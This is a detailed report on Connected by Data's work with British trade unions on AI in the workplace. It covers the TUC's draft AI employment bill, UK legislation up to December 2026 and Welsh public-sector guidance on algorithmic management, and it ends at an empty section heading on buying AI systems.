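# Connected by Data's work with trade unions on AI in the workplace

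## Connected by Data and its case for a collective voice at work

Connected by Data is a British non-profit company that campaigns for communities to have a say in how organisations use data and artificial intelligence. Since 2023 it has also worked with trade unions, especially the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation to which most large British unions belong, and TUC Cymru, its Welsh body. It advised the TUC on a draft law on AI at work, helped TUC Cymru with research and with guidance for public employers in Wales, and ran programmes that prepare unions to bargain over AI. Throughout this work, it has argued that workers need a collective voice in decisions about data and AI because individual rights will not protect them.

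Jeni Tennison, a data specialist who had spent years in the leadership of the Open Data Institute, founded Connected by Data in March 2022 and is its executive director. From the start, she planned for it to last no more than five years. In *Why we’re winding up in 2027*, Tennison (2026) writes that she expected the problem she had identified in 2021 to be out of date by 2026, and wanted an organisation that could concentrate on it and then stop. In the summer of 2026, Macaulay (2026), the head of operations, wrote in *Weeknotes* that the board would discuss in September whether to end the organisation or "regenerate" it in some form.

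Adam Cantwell-Corn, who had co-founded a community-owned magazine in Bristol, built the union programme. In *Adam's leaving blog*, Cantwell-Corn (2026) recalls that he joined Connected by Data in January 2023 and made the case for working with unions himself. From October 2025 he spent three days a week at the TUC, the programme's main partner, and in May 2026 he left to become the TUC's full-time policy lead on AI. His move helps the work to outlast Connected by Data, but it also means that most accounts of the work come from people with a stake in it.

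Foundations have funded most of the organisation's work. Connected by Data's *About us* page lists $275,000 from the Shuttleworth Foundation up to February 2024, $250,000 from the Omidyar Network, $140,000 from Luminate and £125,000 from the Mohn Westlake Foundation. Tennison puts annual turnover at roughly £400,000. The important grant for the union work came later, from the Ford Foundation, which gave $215,000 for July 2025 to December 2026 to help public sector workers shape their employers' uses of AI through training, organising support and education. According to Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2025–26*, Ford funded the programme for education unions.

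### Some terms from employment relations

Algorithmic management is the use of computer systems to make decisions about staff, or to help managers make them, such as whom to hire, who works which shift, how many parcels an hour are enough, and who gets a warning.

Workers can try to influence such a system together in two main ways, consultation and collective bargaining. In consultation, an employer must inform workers or their representatives and consider their views before deciding, but workers cannot veto the decision. In collective bargaining, a union negotiates with an employer to reach an agreement covering a group of workers. An employer normally bargains only with a recognised union, meaning one that it accepts as the group's representative. A recognised union also negotiates for workers in the group who are not members, and a worker can belong to a union that the employer refuses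 to deal with.

Even a recognised union may be unable to negotiate over AI. According to *CWU and AI* (Cantwell-Corn, 2026), many employers regard AI as "management prerogative", something they can decide on without bargaining or even consultation.

### The argument, step by step

Tennison (2022) set out the first part of the case in *Connected by data*, in the month she founded the organisation. She had citizens and consumers in mind more than employees. She argued that because companies process people's data together, people need to make decisions about it together. What Netflix recommends to one viewer, for example, depends on what other viewers liked.

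That September, Tennison (2022) put the point in legal terms in *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, a briefing on a government bill that Parliament never passed. She wrote that organisations pool data to find trends and predict behaviour, so a decision about one person may have little to do with that person's own data. Data protection law gives rights to "data subjects", the people whom the data describes. She wanted rights for "decision subjects" too, the people whom the decisions affect.

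To see why the distinction matters at work, suppose a warehouse employer sets the hourly target at the pace of the fastest quarter of its pickers. A slower picker can ask for every record the employer holds on her and still learn very little about the target, because the employer based it on her colleagues' speeds.

The second step is about the limits of what one person can find out and do. Someone who sees a single price or search result cannot tell whether other people get better ones, so this kind of bias is visible only across a group. Tennison thinks individual consent doesn't help much either, because the processing is too complex, people often have no real choice of service, and companies arrange the choices to suit themselves. She compares this to food safety, where nobody expects shoppers to check their own food for plastic. Cantwell-Corn applied the argument to employment, where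 workers formed unions because of the imbalance of power.

The argument so far doesn't require a union. A regulator with access to an employer's data could look for bias across a whole workforce, and might well do it better than a shop steward. The third step gives a reason to involve workers by pointing to what they know. Its fullest statement is in the TUC's recent *Lessons from education unions building power on AI*, which Connected by Data co-wrote. Software for pupils can record how long a child spends on a task and what share of answers are right. It is much less able to detect the gap in knowledge that stops a child from understanding, or how frustrated the child is. A teacher notices those things, but a designer who works from the recorded measures may never learn that they matter.

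An employer could still gather that knowledge with a staff survey and then ignore it. Tennison complained in her founding essay that participation exercises "lack teeth", because an organisation can hold a citizens' jury without having to act on its conclusions. Workers therefore need representatives who have enough power to make an employer respond and who can, in the words of Connected by Data's *Giving workers a powerful say*, "participate, shape and contest technology at work".

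Some of the organisation's early proposals followed from this. Tennison's briefing asked Parliament to let unions complain on behalf of data subjects and decision subjects, and to keep the duty to consult people during risk assessments. The organisation also commissioned a law firm, AWO, to examine what protection people have against harms from data that is not about them. According to Connected by Data (2024), AWO concluded that even without explicit collective data rights, civil society groups are needed to support collective redress.

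The first two steps seem sound, and the third is plausible wherever a job involves judgement. The fourth is the hardest to establish because it predicts what happens when workers have representatives, and checking that requires evidence from real workplaces.

### Three workers in Parliament

Connected by Data had trouble finding such cases at first. In February 2023, *Weeknotes* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) described the search for people whose experience could make the campaign's case to journalists and politicians. A union contact had called these stories a "holy grail". On 20 June, the organisation and Mary Towers of the TUC's AI project brought three workers to a House of Commons committee room to question MPs. Connected by Data published the organisers' own account of the event, and the organisers helped to pick the speakers, so the testimony can show how a problem arises but not how common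 it is.

Garfield Hylton, a GMB union member who worked at Amazon's warehouse in Coventry, described discipline based on opaque performance targets that kept changing. The system made no meaningful allowance for faults in the warehouse's own processes, or for injury or illness.

Using individual rights, Hylton could request his own records, ask for adjustments under equality law if he had a disability, and with luck he might overturn a warning. But the target would still apply to everyone else. A collective agreement could deal with the target itself, for instance by requiring notice before it changes or by not counting minutes lost to a breakdown. But Amazon did not recognise the GMB at Coventry, so the union's only means of getting such an agreement was industrial action, which its members were already taking.

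Hylton asked the MPs about legislation. He said the government's AI white paper contained good principles, but without legal force they gave a company like Amazon no reason to change. Damian Collins, a Conservative MP and former technology minister, accepted that new legislation might be necessary, but first wanted to know whether existing protections, including employment law, could be applied to companies working with AI. Stephanie Peacock, then a Labour shadow minister, replied that existing protections could not deliver what workers needed after a period of "sustained attack" on union rights. Mick Whitley, a Labour MP with his own bill on AI and workers' rights, compared AI with health and safety, where legislation had brought improvements across the economy and voluntary measures would not have been reliable.

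Collins's question was fair, and neither reply quite answers it. Showing that the existing law is inadequate would take cases in which workers relied on it and it failed them. Hylton's complaint comes closer to this than either MP did, because his remedies applied to his own record but the grievance was about a rule for the whole warehouse. The politicians also disagreed less than it seems. Collins agreed that technology companies do not do what legislators want unless the law requires it, and he favoured a right to know when and how AI is used at work.

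Royal Mail is the better test of collective bargaining because the union there already had an agreement. Luke Elgar, a postal worker on the national executive of the Communication Workers Union (CWU), told MPs that agreements could make technology work "for the benefit of everyone, not just a whip for those who wield it". He described increasingly close control of postal workers' time, and wrote afterwards that the company used AI to track them and dictate walking speeds. A postal worker acting alone could obtain a copy of the tracking data and dispute a manager's interpretation of it. The union had obtained more than that three years earlier, in its 2020 agreement with the company. *What do data rights do for workers?* (Dencik, Brand and Murphy, 2024) reports that Royal Mail agreed that technology would not "dehumanise" the workplace or replace negotiation, and that the CWU accepted a system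 for scanning in and out on condition that the data would have no link to pay.

No individual request for data could have produced those gains. Yet by 2023 Elgar was describing intensified surveillance, and MPs had rebuked Royal Mail's managers over monitoring that the managers had earlier denied. The tracking may have kept to the letter of the agreement, but the case shows that an employer can recognise a union, sign an agreement on technology and still tighten control in ways its workers resent.

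Laurence Bouvard, a voice-over artist and actress, faced a different problem. People in her line of work were already losing jobs to generative AI, which developers had trained on performers' voices and creative work, often without telling or paying them. She blamed copyright law dating from the age of the cassette. A stronger individual right would help more here than in the other two cases, because a performer who controls her recordings can refuse a licence or charge for one. Collins said that AI developers should not be able to take people's work for free.

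Connected by Data questions that remedy because property rights may strengthen the current copyright holder, who is often not the artist. A further problem, which follows from Tennison's first premise, is that a performer who withholds her voice can still lose work to a system trained on other people's voices. A collective agreement could set minimum terms for consent and payment, so that producers could not turn to another actor who would accept less. However, it would bind only the producers who signed it, and the developer of the AI model may have no contract with any performer.

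### What data rights do for workers

Dencik and colleagues examined the choice between individual data rights and collective power more systematically. They read union documents from 2018 to 2021 and, in 2021, interviewed senior officials from 15 unions and union bodies, including the TUC, the CWU and the GMB. They chose interviewees for relevance and through existing contacts, and looked beyond the gig economy. The study is therefore good evidence of what union officials thought shortly before ChatGPT appeared, but weaker evidence of what happened to their members.

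The officials found data rights useful because they gave unions a way into policy debates when the government was hostile to unions, could strengthen a collective agreement, and were of some use to workers without one. But the law's focus on the individual data subject left a gap, and an official from the union Prospect complained that the data protection regulator did not deal with data about groups.

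Many thought data rights were most useful inside collective agreements, and some unions had already negotiated limits on how employers used data. Unison and Prospect limited the Environment Agency's use of surveillance in engineers' vans. The CWU stopped one employer from using driver safety data in disciplinary cases. Unite won an agreement for technology representatives, modelled loosely on health and safety representatives and trained to understand what a new system does.

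The officials acknowledged that collective bargaining had limits. Unions negotiated over each technology separately. The transport union TSSA prevented some uses of vehicle trackers and wearable devices but could not get agreement on body-worn cameras. Some officials thought bargaining put a union in a stronger position than legislation did. A CWU official disagreed because collective agreements are not legally binding, so once an employer tires of one, "the workers are back to having no protection".

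Dencik and colleagues conclude that data rights are fully meaningful only where workers already have some democratic say in the workplace. Without that say, they argue, these rights can divert effort from building workers' power and may even make oppressive technology look legitimate. In support, they cite research on Germany and Norway by Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady (2023), which found that workers are better able to shape or resist data-driven systems where unions are strong and workers have formal rights to take part in decisions.

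This mostly supports Connected by Data's turn towards unions. It gives less support to the 2022 briefing, which relied heavily on new rights for decision subjects. The worry about legitimacy remains when a union takes the place of the individual. One official told the researchers that a seat at the table might give unions more control from the start, but might equally amount to approving a system they should have resisted. The TUC and Connected by Data allow for refusal, at least on paper, since their joint report includes whether to adopt AI at all among the decisions in which workers should have a stake.

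### Who speaks for everyone else

The same joint report puts union membership at 49.9% of workers in the public sector and 11.7% in the private sector. These figures do not measure how many workers collective agreements cover, because a recognised union also bargains for non-members. Still, an argument for union representation has to account for the nearly nine in ten private sector workers who belong to no union. An official from Prospect told Dencik and colleagues that unions had to be realistic about workplaces without collective bargaining.

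Connected by Data started its largest union project in education rather than in those workplaces. Its *Building worker's power to shape public sector AI* lists high union density among the reasons. The choice is defensible because organised workers have leverage, and public employees also use AI on patients, pupils and benefit claimants. But success among teachers would be weak evidence about what would work in a warehouse like Hylton's.

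There are other ways to reach workers who have no recognised union. In Germany, employees can elect a works council whether or not they belong to a union, and the council has legal powers over some uses of technology. The Unite official wanted Britain to consider works councils, or agreements that cover a whole sector instead of a single employer. Either would need a large change in British employment relations. A statute that places duties on every employer would be simpler and would also cover workers without a union, though someone would still have to enforce it. The TUC took this approach in its draft law on AI at work.

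## The TUC's draft law on AI at work

On 18 April 2024, the TUC published the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill, a complete draft law that a government or an MP could take up. It would place duties on employers that use AI in important decisions about their staff, including employers that don't recognise a union. By December 2026, none of it had become law, although the government was consulting on a narrower duty on workplace monitoring.

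### How the TUC made it

Most of the main ideas are older than the draft. In May 2023, Mick Whitley presented a bill to the Commons based on a manifesto the TUC had published in 2021. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Workers’ Rights)* (2023), the bill would have made employers consult staff and unions before introducing AI, and given workers a right to human review of high-risk decisions. Whitley said he was "realistic about its chances of becoming law", and it did not pass. In June 2023, the TUC (2023) called for a register of high-risk systems that workers and job applicants could consult.

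In September 2023, the TUC set up a taskforce to write a full text, with help from the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at the University of Cambridge. Two barristers, Robin Allen KC and Dee Masters, drafted it. An advisory committee met three times between September 2023 and February 2024. According to the TUC, members received the latest version before each meeting and commented on it, and the lawyers revised it afterwards.

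Connected by Data sat on this committee with techUK, which represents technology companies, and the CIPD, the professional body for human resources managers. Several unions, research institutes and MPs from different parties also took part. The TUC states that the policy in the draft is its own, not the committee members'.

Connected by Data describes itself as a "special advisor" on its project page, *AI and Employment Bill*. Neither that page nor the TUC's account identifies a provision that it influenced. The explanatory notes in *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill* (Allen and Masters, 2024) credit the Institute for the Future of Work, among others, with proposals that the risk assessment builds on, and the think tank Autonomy with the right to disconnect. The notes mention Connected by Data only as a committee member. Connected by Data may well have improved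 the wording, but there is no published basis for crediting it with any particular clause.

### Which decisions it covers

Nearly all the duties depend on whether an employer is engaged in "high-risk decision-making". An employer does this when it uses an AI system to make or support a decision about its workers or jobseekers that could have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Schedule 2 of the draft lists decisions that count as high-risk unless the employer proves otherwise. They include decisions about recruitment, pay, hours, performance, discipline and dismissal, as well as surveillance of workers' movements.

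The word "supports" makes the draft much broader than data protection law, whose rules on automated decisions apply only when no human is meaningfully involved. If a bank used AI to rank its staff and a manager adjusted the list before setting bonuses, those rules might not apply, but the TUC's draft still would.

The system also doesn't have to use data about workers. Allen and Masters give the example of a supermarket that uses AI to set shift times and staff numbers based on footfall and the weather. The draft would cover this because the decisions affect staff. That goes some way towards the rights for "decision subjects" that Tennison asked for in 2022, though the similarity doesn't show that the idea came from her organisation.

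### What an employer would have to do

Before using AI for high-risk decisions, an employer would have to complete a Workplace AI Risk Assessment (WAIRA). The WAIRA would have to describe the system, its purpose, the logic behind its decisions, the data it uses and how the employer will check its accuracy. It would also have to assess the risks to workers' rights under health and safety, human rights, equality and data protection law, and set out measures to eliminate those risks.

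The employer would repeat the assessment at least every 12 months. In later assessments, it would have to report harmful incidents, how often people had changed the system's decisions, and how the system had affected groups that equality law protects. In one of Allen and Masters's examples, software flags warehouse workers who seem to be acting unsafely. After a year, a manager checks 10% of the alerts against CCTV, records how many were wrong and looks for groups that were wrongly flagged more often than others.

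At least a month before using the system, the employer would have to share the WAIRA with its workers, listen to their concerns and discuss how to remove or change anything harmful. It would have to repeat this every 12 months. But the draft doesn't forbid an employer from going ahead after a worrying assessment, as long as the system is otherwise lawful.

The employer would also keep a register of its high-risk systems, open to workers and jobseekers. Each entry would give the system's purpose, the decisions it contributes to, the type of data it uses and the date of any WAIRA. The employer would have three months after first using a system to register it, so the register would give little early warning.

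Someone harmed by a high-risk decision could request a written explanation within three months of learning about it, and reconsideration by a human within six months. The employer would normally have 28 days to respond. The person reconsidering the decision would need suitable training and the power to change it. Employers could refuse requests that are not reasonably practicable to meet. An example might be a man asking why he never saw an advert for a nursing job, when recruitment software had chosen the advert's audience from more than a million people.

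The employer would have a separate duty to consult workers' representatives. If it recognises a union for the affected employees, it would have to consult that union. Otherwise, it could consult representatives whom the employees had already elected or appointed for other purposes, or arrange an election. These talks would also start at least a month before the employer used the system and recur every 12 months. The employer would have to enter them "with a view to reaching agreement", but could still introduce the system if they failed. Allen and Masters took this model from redundancy law.

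This duty applies only to employees, whereas the duty to share the WAIRA also applies to "workers", a broader legal category. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber's drivers were workers, for example, but that does not make them employees. Drivers like them would see the assessment but would probably have no right to consultation through representatives.

A union could also request the data about its members that an employer uses, or plans to use, in AI decision-making. The employer would have two months to supply it, and the request could cover no more than the previous 52 weeks. The data would be anonymous unless members agreed otherwise in writing, and any member could opt out. Unlike the right to consultation, this right would not depend on the employer recognising the union. But it would cover only the union's own members, so a union that had one in ten workers as members might struggle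 to tell whether a system was treating some groups worse than others.

The draft law would also ban emotion recognition that harms workers and give employees a right to disconnect outside working hours. Employers would have to prove that their AI had not discriminated. They would have a defence if they had not created or modified the system, had audited it before use and had put safeguards in place.

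### Remedies and their limits

Workers could enforce most of these rights in an employment tribunal, where each side usually pays its own costs. The employer would have to show that it had complied. A tribunal could award compensation, including for injured feelings, and recommend changes. For example, it might recommend that an employer retrain its staff, or stop using a system if the employer cannot explain the main factors the system takes into account.

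The tribunal could not force an employer to follow a recommendation. It could only award more compensation if the employer was to blame for ignoring one. A low cap on compensation would therefore make breaking the law a minor expense for an employer as large as Amazon. The draft gives the maximum amounts as "£xx", leaving ministers to fill in the figures. One clause refers instead to the maximum fine in data protection law, which for a company is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but a later clause leaves what seems to be the same maximum blank.

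The draft law also cites the wrong sections in its clause on complaints about consultation with representatives, so on a literal reading, nobody could use that clause to enforce the duty to consult. A parliamentary drafter could easily correct this, but the caps are harder to fix because they are a political choice.

The protection against dismissal is stronger. From an employee's first day, a dismissal would be automatically unfair if the main reason was unfair reliance on high-risk decision-making. Allen and Masters imagine an employee dismissed after six months because an AI tool issued three misconduct warnings. The employee had asked for a human to reconsider the warnings, but nobody did, so the dismissal would be unfair.

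### A warehouse that scores its staff

Suppose a warehouse uses AI to score each picker's speed and issue a warning to anyone who misses the target. This system is high-risk because Schedule 2 includes both performance and discipline. The employer would have to explain the system's logic in the WAIRA. If the target is the pace of the fastest quarter of pickers, the workers should learn this at least a month before the system starts, in time to object.

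Under the draft, Amazon could have consulted other elected representatives at Garfield Hylton's warehouse and left out the GMB, which it did not recognise. But the GMB could still have asked for its members' data, which might have helped it show how the targets worked in practice.

If a conveyor breaks down and a picker gets a warning for being slow, the draft would let her have a human reconsider the warning. The target would change only if the employer agreed to change it during consultation, or if the workers had enough power to insist. The draft would give them information and time to prepare, which are useful in bargaining, but not bargaining power itself.

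### A chatbot that replaces staff

Suppose a company installs a chatbot to answer customers' questions and then needs only half of its call-centre staff. On the most natural reading of the draft, the company could install the chatbot without a WAIRA, an entry in the register or any consultation. Schedule 2 includes "steps in relation to the termination of employment", but it only helps to determine which decisions are high-risk once an AI system has taken or supported a decision about workers. Here the chatbot deals with customers, and managers decide to cut the jobs.

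A union could dispute that reading by arguing that the chatbot's performance figures "supported" the decision to cut jobs. Allen and Masters's examples leave some room for argument. In their examples, the draft does not cover an AI system that plans a bottle factory's output, because it does not affect shifts or make decisions about workers, but it does cover the supermarket system that determines how many workers a shop needs. If the call centre used AI to work out how many people to keep, or to choose whom to dismiss, the draft would apply.

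Existing law requires collective consultation when an employer proposes at least 20 redundancies at one establishment within 90 days, but by then the company may have bought and installed the chatbot. The company can also avoid redundancies, and therefore this consultation, by not replacing people who leave.

Connected by Data's case study of the Legal Aid Agency, which pays lawyers for publicly funded cases, shows why this gap matters. The case study appears in *Building a pro-worker AI innovation strategy*, the TUC's 2025 strategy on AI, written by Cantwell-Corn. In 2016, the agency introduced an automated system for assessing barristers' claims without consulting its case workers. The system got 19% of claims wrong, compared with 3% for the case workers, and a union representative was central to identifying the problem. This is good evidence that staff know things that managers need to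 know. Yet the TUC's draft would probably not have required consultation, because the system made decisions about barristers' fees and not about the agency's staff.

### How lawyers and employers responded

The day after publication, lawyers at CMS, a firm that advises employers, warned in *Is the UK’s “pro-innovation” approach to AI regulation sustainable?* of a "substantial (and human) administrative burden" and doubted that Parliament would find time for the draft. They also found the right to disconnect "slightly incongruous", though they could see a link with workers' concerns about monitoring.

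The warning about the burden is reasonable. An employer that used AI only to plan rotas would need an assessment, a register entry and two sets of consultations, and would have to repeat most of this every year. But the information for representatives is almost the same as the WAIRA's contents, so much of the extra work would be talking to people, which is the purpose of the draft. Ministers could also relax several duties for employers with fewer than ten staff.

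Another firm, Linklaters, was more positive. In *What might AI regulation in the UK workplace look like?*, it called the draft a "helpful blueprint" but pointed out that the draft had no government backing. It also noted that the sanctions were light. Under the EU's AI Act, an employer that breaks the ban on emotion recognition risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whereas the TUC's draft provides for a tribunal claim for compensation.

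Employers' own views are harder to establish. TechUK and the CIPD were on the committee, but given the TUC's disclaimer, their membership is not an endorsement. The TUC's launch statement, *UK is “losing race against time” to regulate AI in the workplace*, quotes a fellow of BCS, the professional body for computing, who called the draft a "balanced framework". It also reports a YouGov poll in which 69% of working adults thought employers should have to consult staff before introducing technologies such as AI. The principle of consultation is evidently popular, but the poll question was too general to show how many people would support the draft's detailed duties.

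### The law in December 2026

Connected by Data had also tried to influence data protection law through Tennison's 2022 briefing on the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill. The bill fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election, and the new Labour government replaced it with a bill that became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

The 2025 Act met one of Tennison's requests by leaving the rules on risk assessment unchanged. An employer planning risky uses of personal data must still seek the views of workers or their representatives "where appropriate". The Act did not create general rights for decision subjects or give unions their own right to complain. Many other groups had also objected to weakening risk assessments, so it is hard to tell from the outcome how much influence Connected by Data had.

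The Act moved away from what the TUC wanted on automated decisions. The previous rule generally barred organisations from making significant decisions by automated means alone, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The Act permits such decisions in most circumstances, with tighter limits where they rely on sensitive data such as health records. People must still be able to get information about a decision, contest it and have a human intervene. These safeguards resemble the draft's rights to explanation and reconsideration, but they do not apply if a manager was meaningfully involved in the decision.

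The Employment Rights Act 2025 made it easier for unions to win recognition, but it contains no duty to assess AI or to consult workers about it. Some peers tried to add one. The Institute for the Future of Work explains the reasoning behind an early version of their proposal, and Parallel Parliament's *Employment Rights Bill* (2025) gives the text that a peer moved in the House of Lords that July. The amendment would have required an assessment before an employer introduced any AI system that might significantly affect employment rights and conditions, including workers' contractual status. This test depends on a system's effects rather than on whether it helps to make decisions about workers, so the amendment would have been more likely than the TUC's draft to cover the chatbot.

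The TUC continued to press for its own version. In the 2025 strategy, Cantwell-Corn called for legislation to put the draft into effect, including its assessments, human oversight and data rights. He also wanted union recognition law to make new technology a subject of collective bargaining, and sector-wide agreements setting standards for AI. These two proposals would offer call-centre staff more than the draft does, since a union could negotiate over whether and how to introduce the chatbot.

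The government is considering something narrower than the TUC's draft. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised that proposals to introduce surveillance technology would be subject to "consultation and negotiation, with a view to agreement" with unions, or with elected representatives where there was no union. The TUC's draft contains a similar duty to consult representatives. By August 2026, ministers were consulting on workplace monitoring, according to TechRadar's *UK government could force bosses to consult employees*.

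Cantwell-Corn, by then at the TUC, was the lead author of its response, *Make Work Pay*. It cites a 2020 survey of 7,500 members of the union Prospect, more than 70% of whom had "no confidence" in how their employers involved them in decisions about technology. The CWU also responded, arguing that monitoring costs employers money because it increases stress and sickness absence and makes staff more likely to leave (CWU Eastern No5 Branch, *CWU response to government consultation on workplace monitoring technologies*, 2026). Gillham, Pati and Alam, lawyers at Morrison Foerster, were less sure that new rules would help businesses, and asked in *Monitoring Technologies in UK Workplaces* (2026) whether the proposals would provide clarity or "simply add complexity".

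The government had still not settled the matter on 3 December, when Hodge (2026) wrote about it in *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools*. A duty to consult over monitoring would help pickers whose employer tracks their movements. It would probably do nothing about the supermarket's rota software or the chatbot, since both can run without monitoring anyone at work.

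## Rules for public employers in Wales

The Welsh Government could not have passed the TUC's draft law, because Westminster controls employment law in Wales. But it has influence over devolved public bodies, such as councils and the Welsh NHS, so TUC Cymru (formerly Wales TUC) sought rules for how these bodies use AI on their staff. Connected by Data helped with the research for this, advised on the rules and wrote a guide to buying AI systems.

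### Social partnership

In Wales, government, employers and unions work out workplace policy together, an arrangement known as social partnership. For devolved public services, they meet in the Workforce Partnership Council. A separate Social Partnership Council has a wider remit that includes private companies and charities. Welsh Government (2024) describes it as a statutory advisory body chaired by the First Minister.

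The Social Partnership and Public Procurement (Wales) Act 2023 created this second council. Since April 2024, it has also required public bodies to "seek consensus or compromise" with their recognised unions, as far as is reasonable, on the well-being objectives that an earlier Welsh law makes them set and on the strategic decisions they take to meet those objectives. A body without a recognised union must do this with other staff representatives. Public bodies must consult while plans are still taking shape and give those they consult enough information and time to respond.

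Public bodies in England have no such duty. Unions in either country can ask to be involved early in a new system, but Welsh unions can also cite a statute. In *The trade union movement and public procurement of data and AI systems*, Cantwell-Corn saw "significant opportunities" in the Welsh duty for unions to influence what public bodies buy.

According to the Act's explanatory notes, the duty does not apply to day-to-day decisions. A council planning to automate most of its contact with residents would probably have to involve its unions, but a manager buying rota software for one care home probably would not. A body still complies if it makes a real attempt at compromise and fails. Each body must send an annual report to the Social Partnership Council, which can only advise.

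### What union representatives described

In January 2024, Wales TUC published research on how trade unionists in Wales experienced AI, which it had worked on with Cantwell-Corn and Juan Grigera, of King's College London. Cantwell-Corn reported in *A snapshot of workers in Wales’ understanding and experience of AI* that workers were well aware of AI in general, but that their involvement with it varied by sector and technology.

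The Wales TUC account of the first workshop identifies representatives by initials. Y, a civil servant, said her employer wanted to use Microsoft's Viva Insights to see how staff spent their time. Managers had told her it would reveal excessive workloads. She was not persuaded, because nothing happened when representatives reported excessive workloads themselves. J worked for a large delivery company, where a tracker put a yellow dot on a map and alerted a manager whenever someone stopped for a minute, even to talk to a customer.

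D, who translated documents into Welsh for the civil service, was less negative. He said technology had in effect made him an editor, and he could now produce more text faster. C, a radiographer, worried that equipment the hospital had not yet started using might misdiagnose patients, and that staff might in time lose their own skill at reading scans.

Computer Weekly's *Welsh workers’ AI experiences shaped by uneven power dynamics* reports that, across the research as a whole, representatives had little information about AI in general or the systems their own employers used, and employers shut them out of decisions almost entirely. These problems reinforce each other, since a union cannot ask to discuss a system it does not know about. Workers had more power in industries such as manufacturing, where unions had a history of organising around technology, but they still had little say.

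The manufacturing finding fits Connected by Data's argument that collective organisation gives workers more influence. But it comes from representatives' own accounts, and manufacturing differs from other sectors in ways other than its unions. Factories have been automating for decades, so their managers may have more practice at introducing machines. The research also drew only on trade unionists, so it does not show what other workers experience. Other workers may have fewer complaints, or they may have more serious ones and nobody to raise them with.

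A later Welsh Government report gives the views of a few workers beyond union activists. A team from the Workforce Partnership Council interviewed four public sector workers and collected questionnaires from nine more, some of whom had answered a call on LinkedIn. One worker complained that new systems are "designed by IT and managers" and not by the people who use them. The report says its results are not representative.

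The Workforce Partnership Council already had principles for digital workplaces, which included consulting workers at an early stage, but none of the representatives at the workshop had heard of them. Y doubted that "early" meant much when her workplace had been introducing digital systems for years. Wales TUC asked the Welsh Government to update the council's agreements and to develop, promote and monitor guidance on involving workers in decisions about technology.

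### Where the guidance came from

On 19 December 2024, the Welsh Government published *Managing Technology that Manages People* on behalf of the Social Partnership Council. Sargeant (2024), the minister responsible, announced that the council had endorsed it.

A working group of union representatives, employers, officials and technical experts had led the council's work on AI. Ruth Brady, regional secretary of the GMB union, chaired the group, according to the Welsh Government's *Agenda item 3* (2024). The guidance credits only one individual, Philippa Collins, a senior lecturer in law at the University of Bristol, for "her significant contribution" to preparing it.

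Connected by Data had a less direct role. Cantwell-Corn writes in *Helping Welsh workers win new standards on AI at work* that he "fed into" the guidance as a member of TUC Cymru's AI reference group. Connected by Data's *A Welsh way for workers and AI* names five unions, the Institute for the Future of Work and Collins among the group's other members. The group also wrote TUC Cymru's evidence to an inquiry by the economy committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament.

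*Agenda item 3* recommends the January research to members of the Social Partnership Council as further reading, so the research reached policymakers. The guidance is also the kind of document Wales TUC had asked for. But Cantwell-Corn does not say which parts he influenced, and Collins and the unions had their own ways of influencing the process.

### The guidance, step by step

The Welsh Government guidance covers any computer system that makes or supports decisions about managing staff in a devolved public body. Under the guidance, employers and unions should first audit the systems already in use and keep a register of them that all staff can read, preferably using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a UK government template for explaining how a public body uses an algorithm. If the audit finds a system that nobody has discussed with the union, the two sides should take it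 through the remaining steps and adjust it where necessary. This partly answers Y's objection, because consultation no longer depends on a system being new.

Before buying or building anything, the two sides should ask whether there is evidence that the problem needs a technological solution and whether the task suits an algorithm. They should also ask whether the organisation is ready, including its staff's skills, its computers and its data.

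They can also agree in advance to rule out some uses. The guidance suggests possible exclusions, including emotion recognition, biometric surveillance, invasive monitoring and any system that automates part of a disciplinary process. A union could therefore object to software that issues warnings to slow workers. The TUC's draft law would have allowed such software, subject to assessment and consultation.

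The next step is to assess the system's effects on data protection and equality, and to carry out a broader algorithmic impact assessment. Employers and unions should look for risks that the law barely covers, such as more intense work or the loss of staff expertise. Representatives should be able to question the supplier, directly or through a manager. They may need training or outside advice to do this well. The guidance recommends considering the time and money involved but does not commit anyone to providing them.

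The project should then continue only if the social partners consider the remaining risks acceptable. On paper, this gives the union something close to a veto. It goes further than the TUC's draft, which would let an employer proceed after consultation had failed.

Once the system is running, representatives should have periodic access to it and be able to examine the decisions it has made or supported. A senior manager should be responsible for the system, understand its limits and have the power to overrule it. A person should be actively involved in any decision that significantly affects an individual. Employers and unions may also agree that staff will receive a personal explanation of such a decision before it takes effect. If the risks become unmanageable, the employer "must remain open to pausing or halting" the system, but the employer decides whether to do so.

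### What the law compels

Most of these steps are recommendations. The council's endorsement means every devolved public body "should" follow the guidance, but the guidance itself sets no penalty for ignoring it. Some of the obligations worded as "must" come from other laws, such as data protection law. No statute requires a Welsh council to keep the register, give union representatives access to a system or wait until they find its risks acceptable.

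The guidance also makes the law sound stronger than it is. It says that public employers' legal duty to work in social partnership extends to "matters relating to the management of their workforce", and that unions can report failures to the Social Partnership Council. The Act limits the duty to well-being objectives and strategic decisions, and many decisions about managing staff will not be strategic.

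The difference would matter in a case like home care in Caerphilly, an example in the guidance. Care workers there carry devices that record their routes and timings. This has made their schedules more accurate, and unions helped resolve concerns about intrusive monitoring. Suppose another council wanted to use the same kind of records to flag slow carers for discipline. Its union could cite the guidance's list of uses to rule out and its test of acceptable risk. If the council went ahead anyway, the union would have to either show that the council had broken data protection, equality or some other law, or put industrial pressure on it.

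A local agreement would put the union in a better position, because the employer could use it to promise to do what the guidance says employers "should" do. The guidance recommends that unions and managers make such agreements, though the promises would usually not be legally binding.

The guidance also doesn't explicitly cover staff using generative AI, such as a nurse who drafts notes with a chatbot. Yet this was the kind of AI that public sector workers in the council's own small study knew best. Ten of the 13 mentioned ChatGPT or generative AI, and many said that ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot was in use where they worked. Until the council issues something more specific, employers should follow its principles for digital workplaces, which the representatives at the workshop had never heard of. Some employers have written their own rules, such as Public Health Wales's guidance for staff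 on using generative AI safely.

### Buying AI systems

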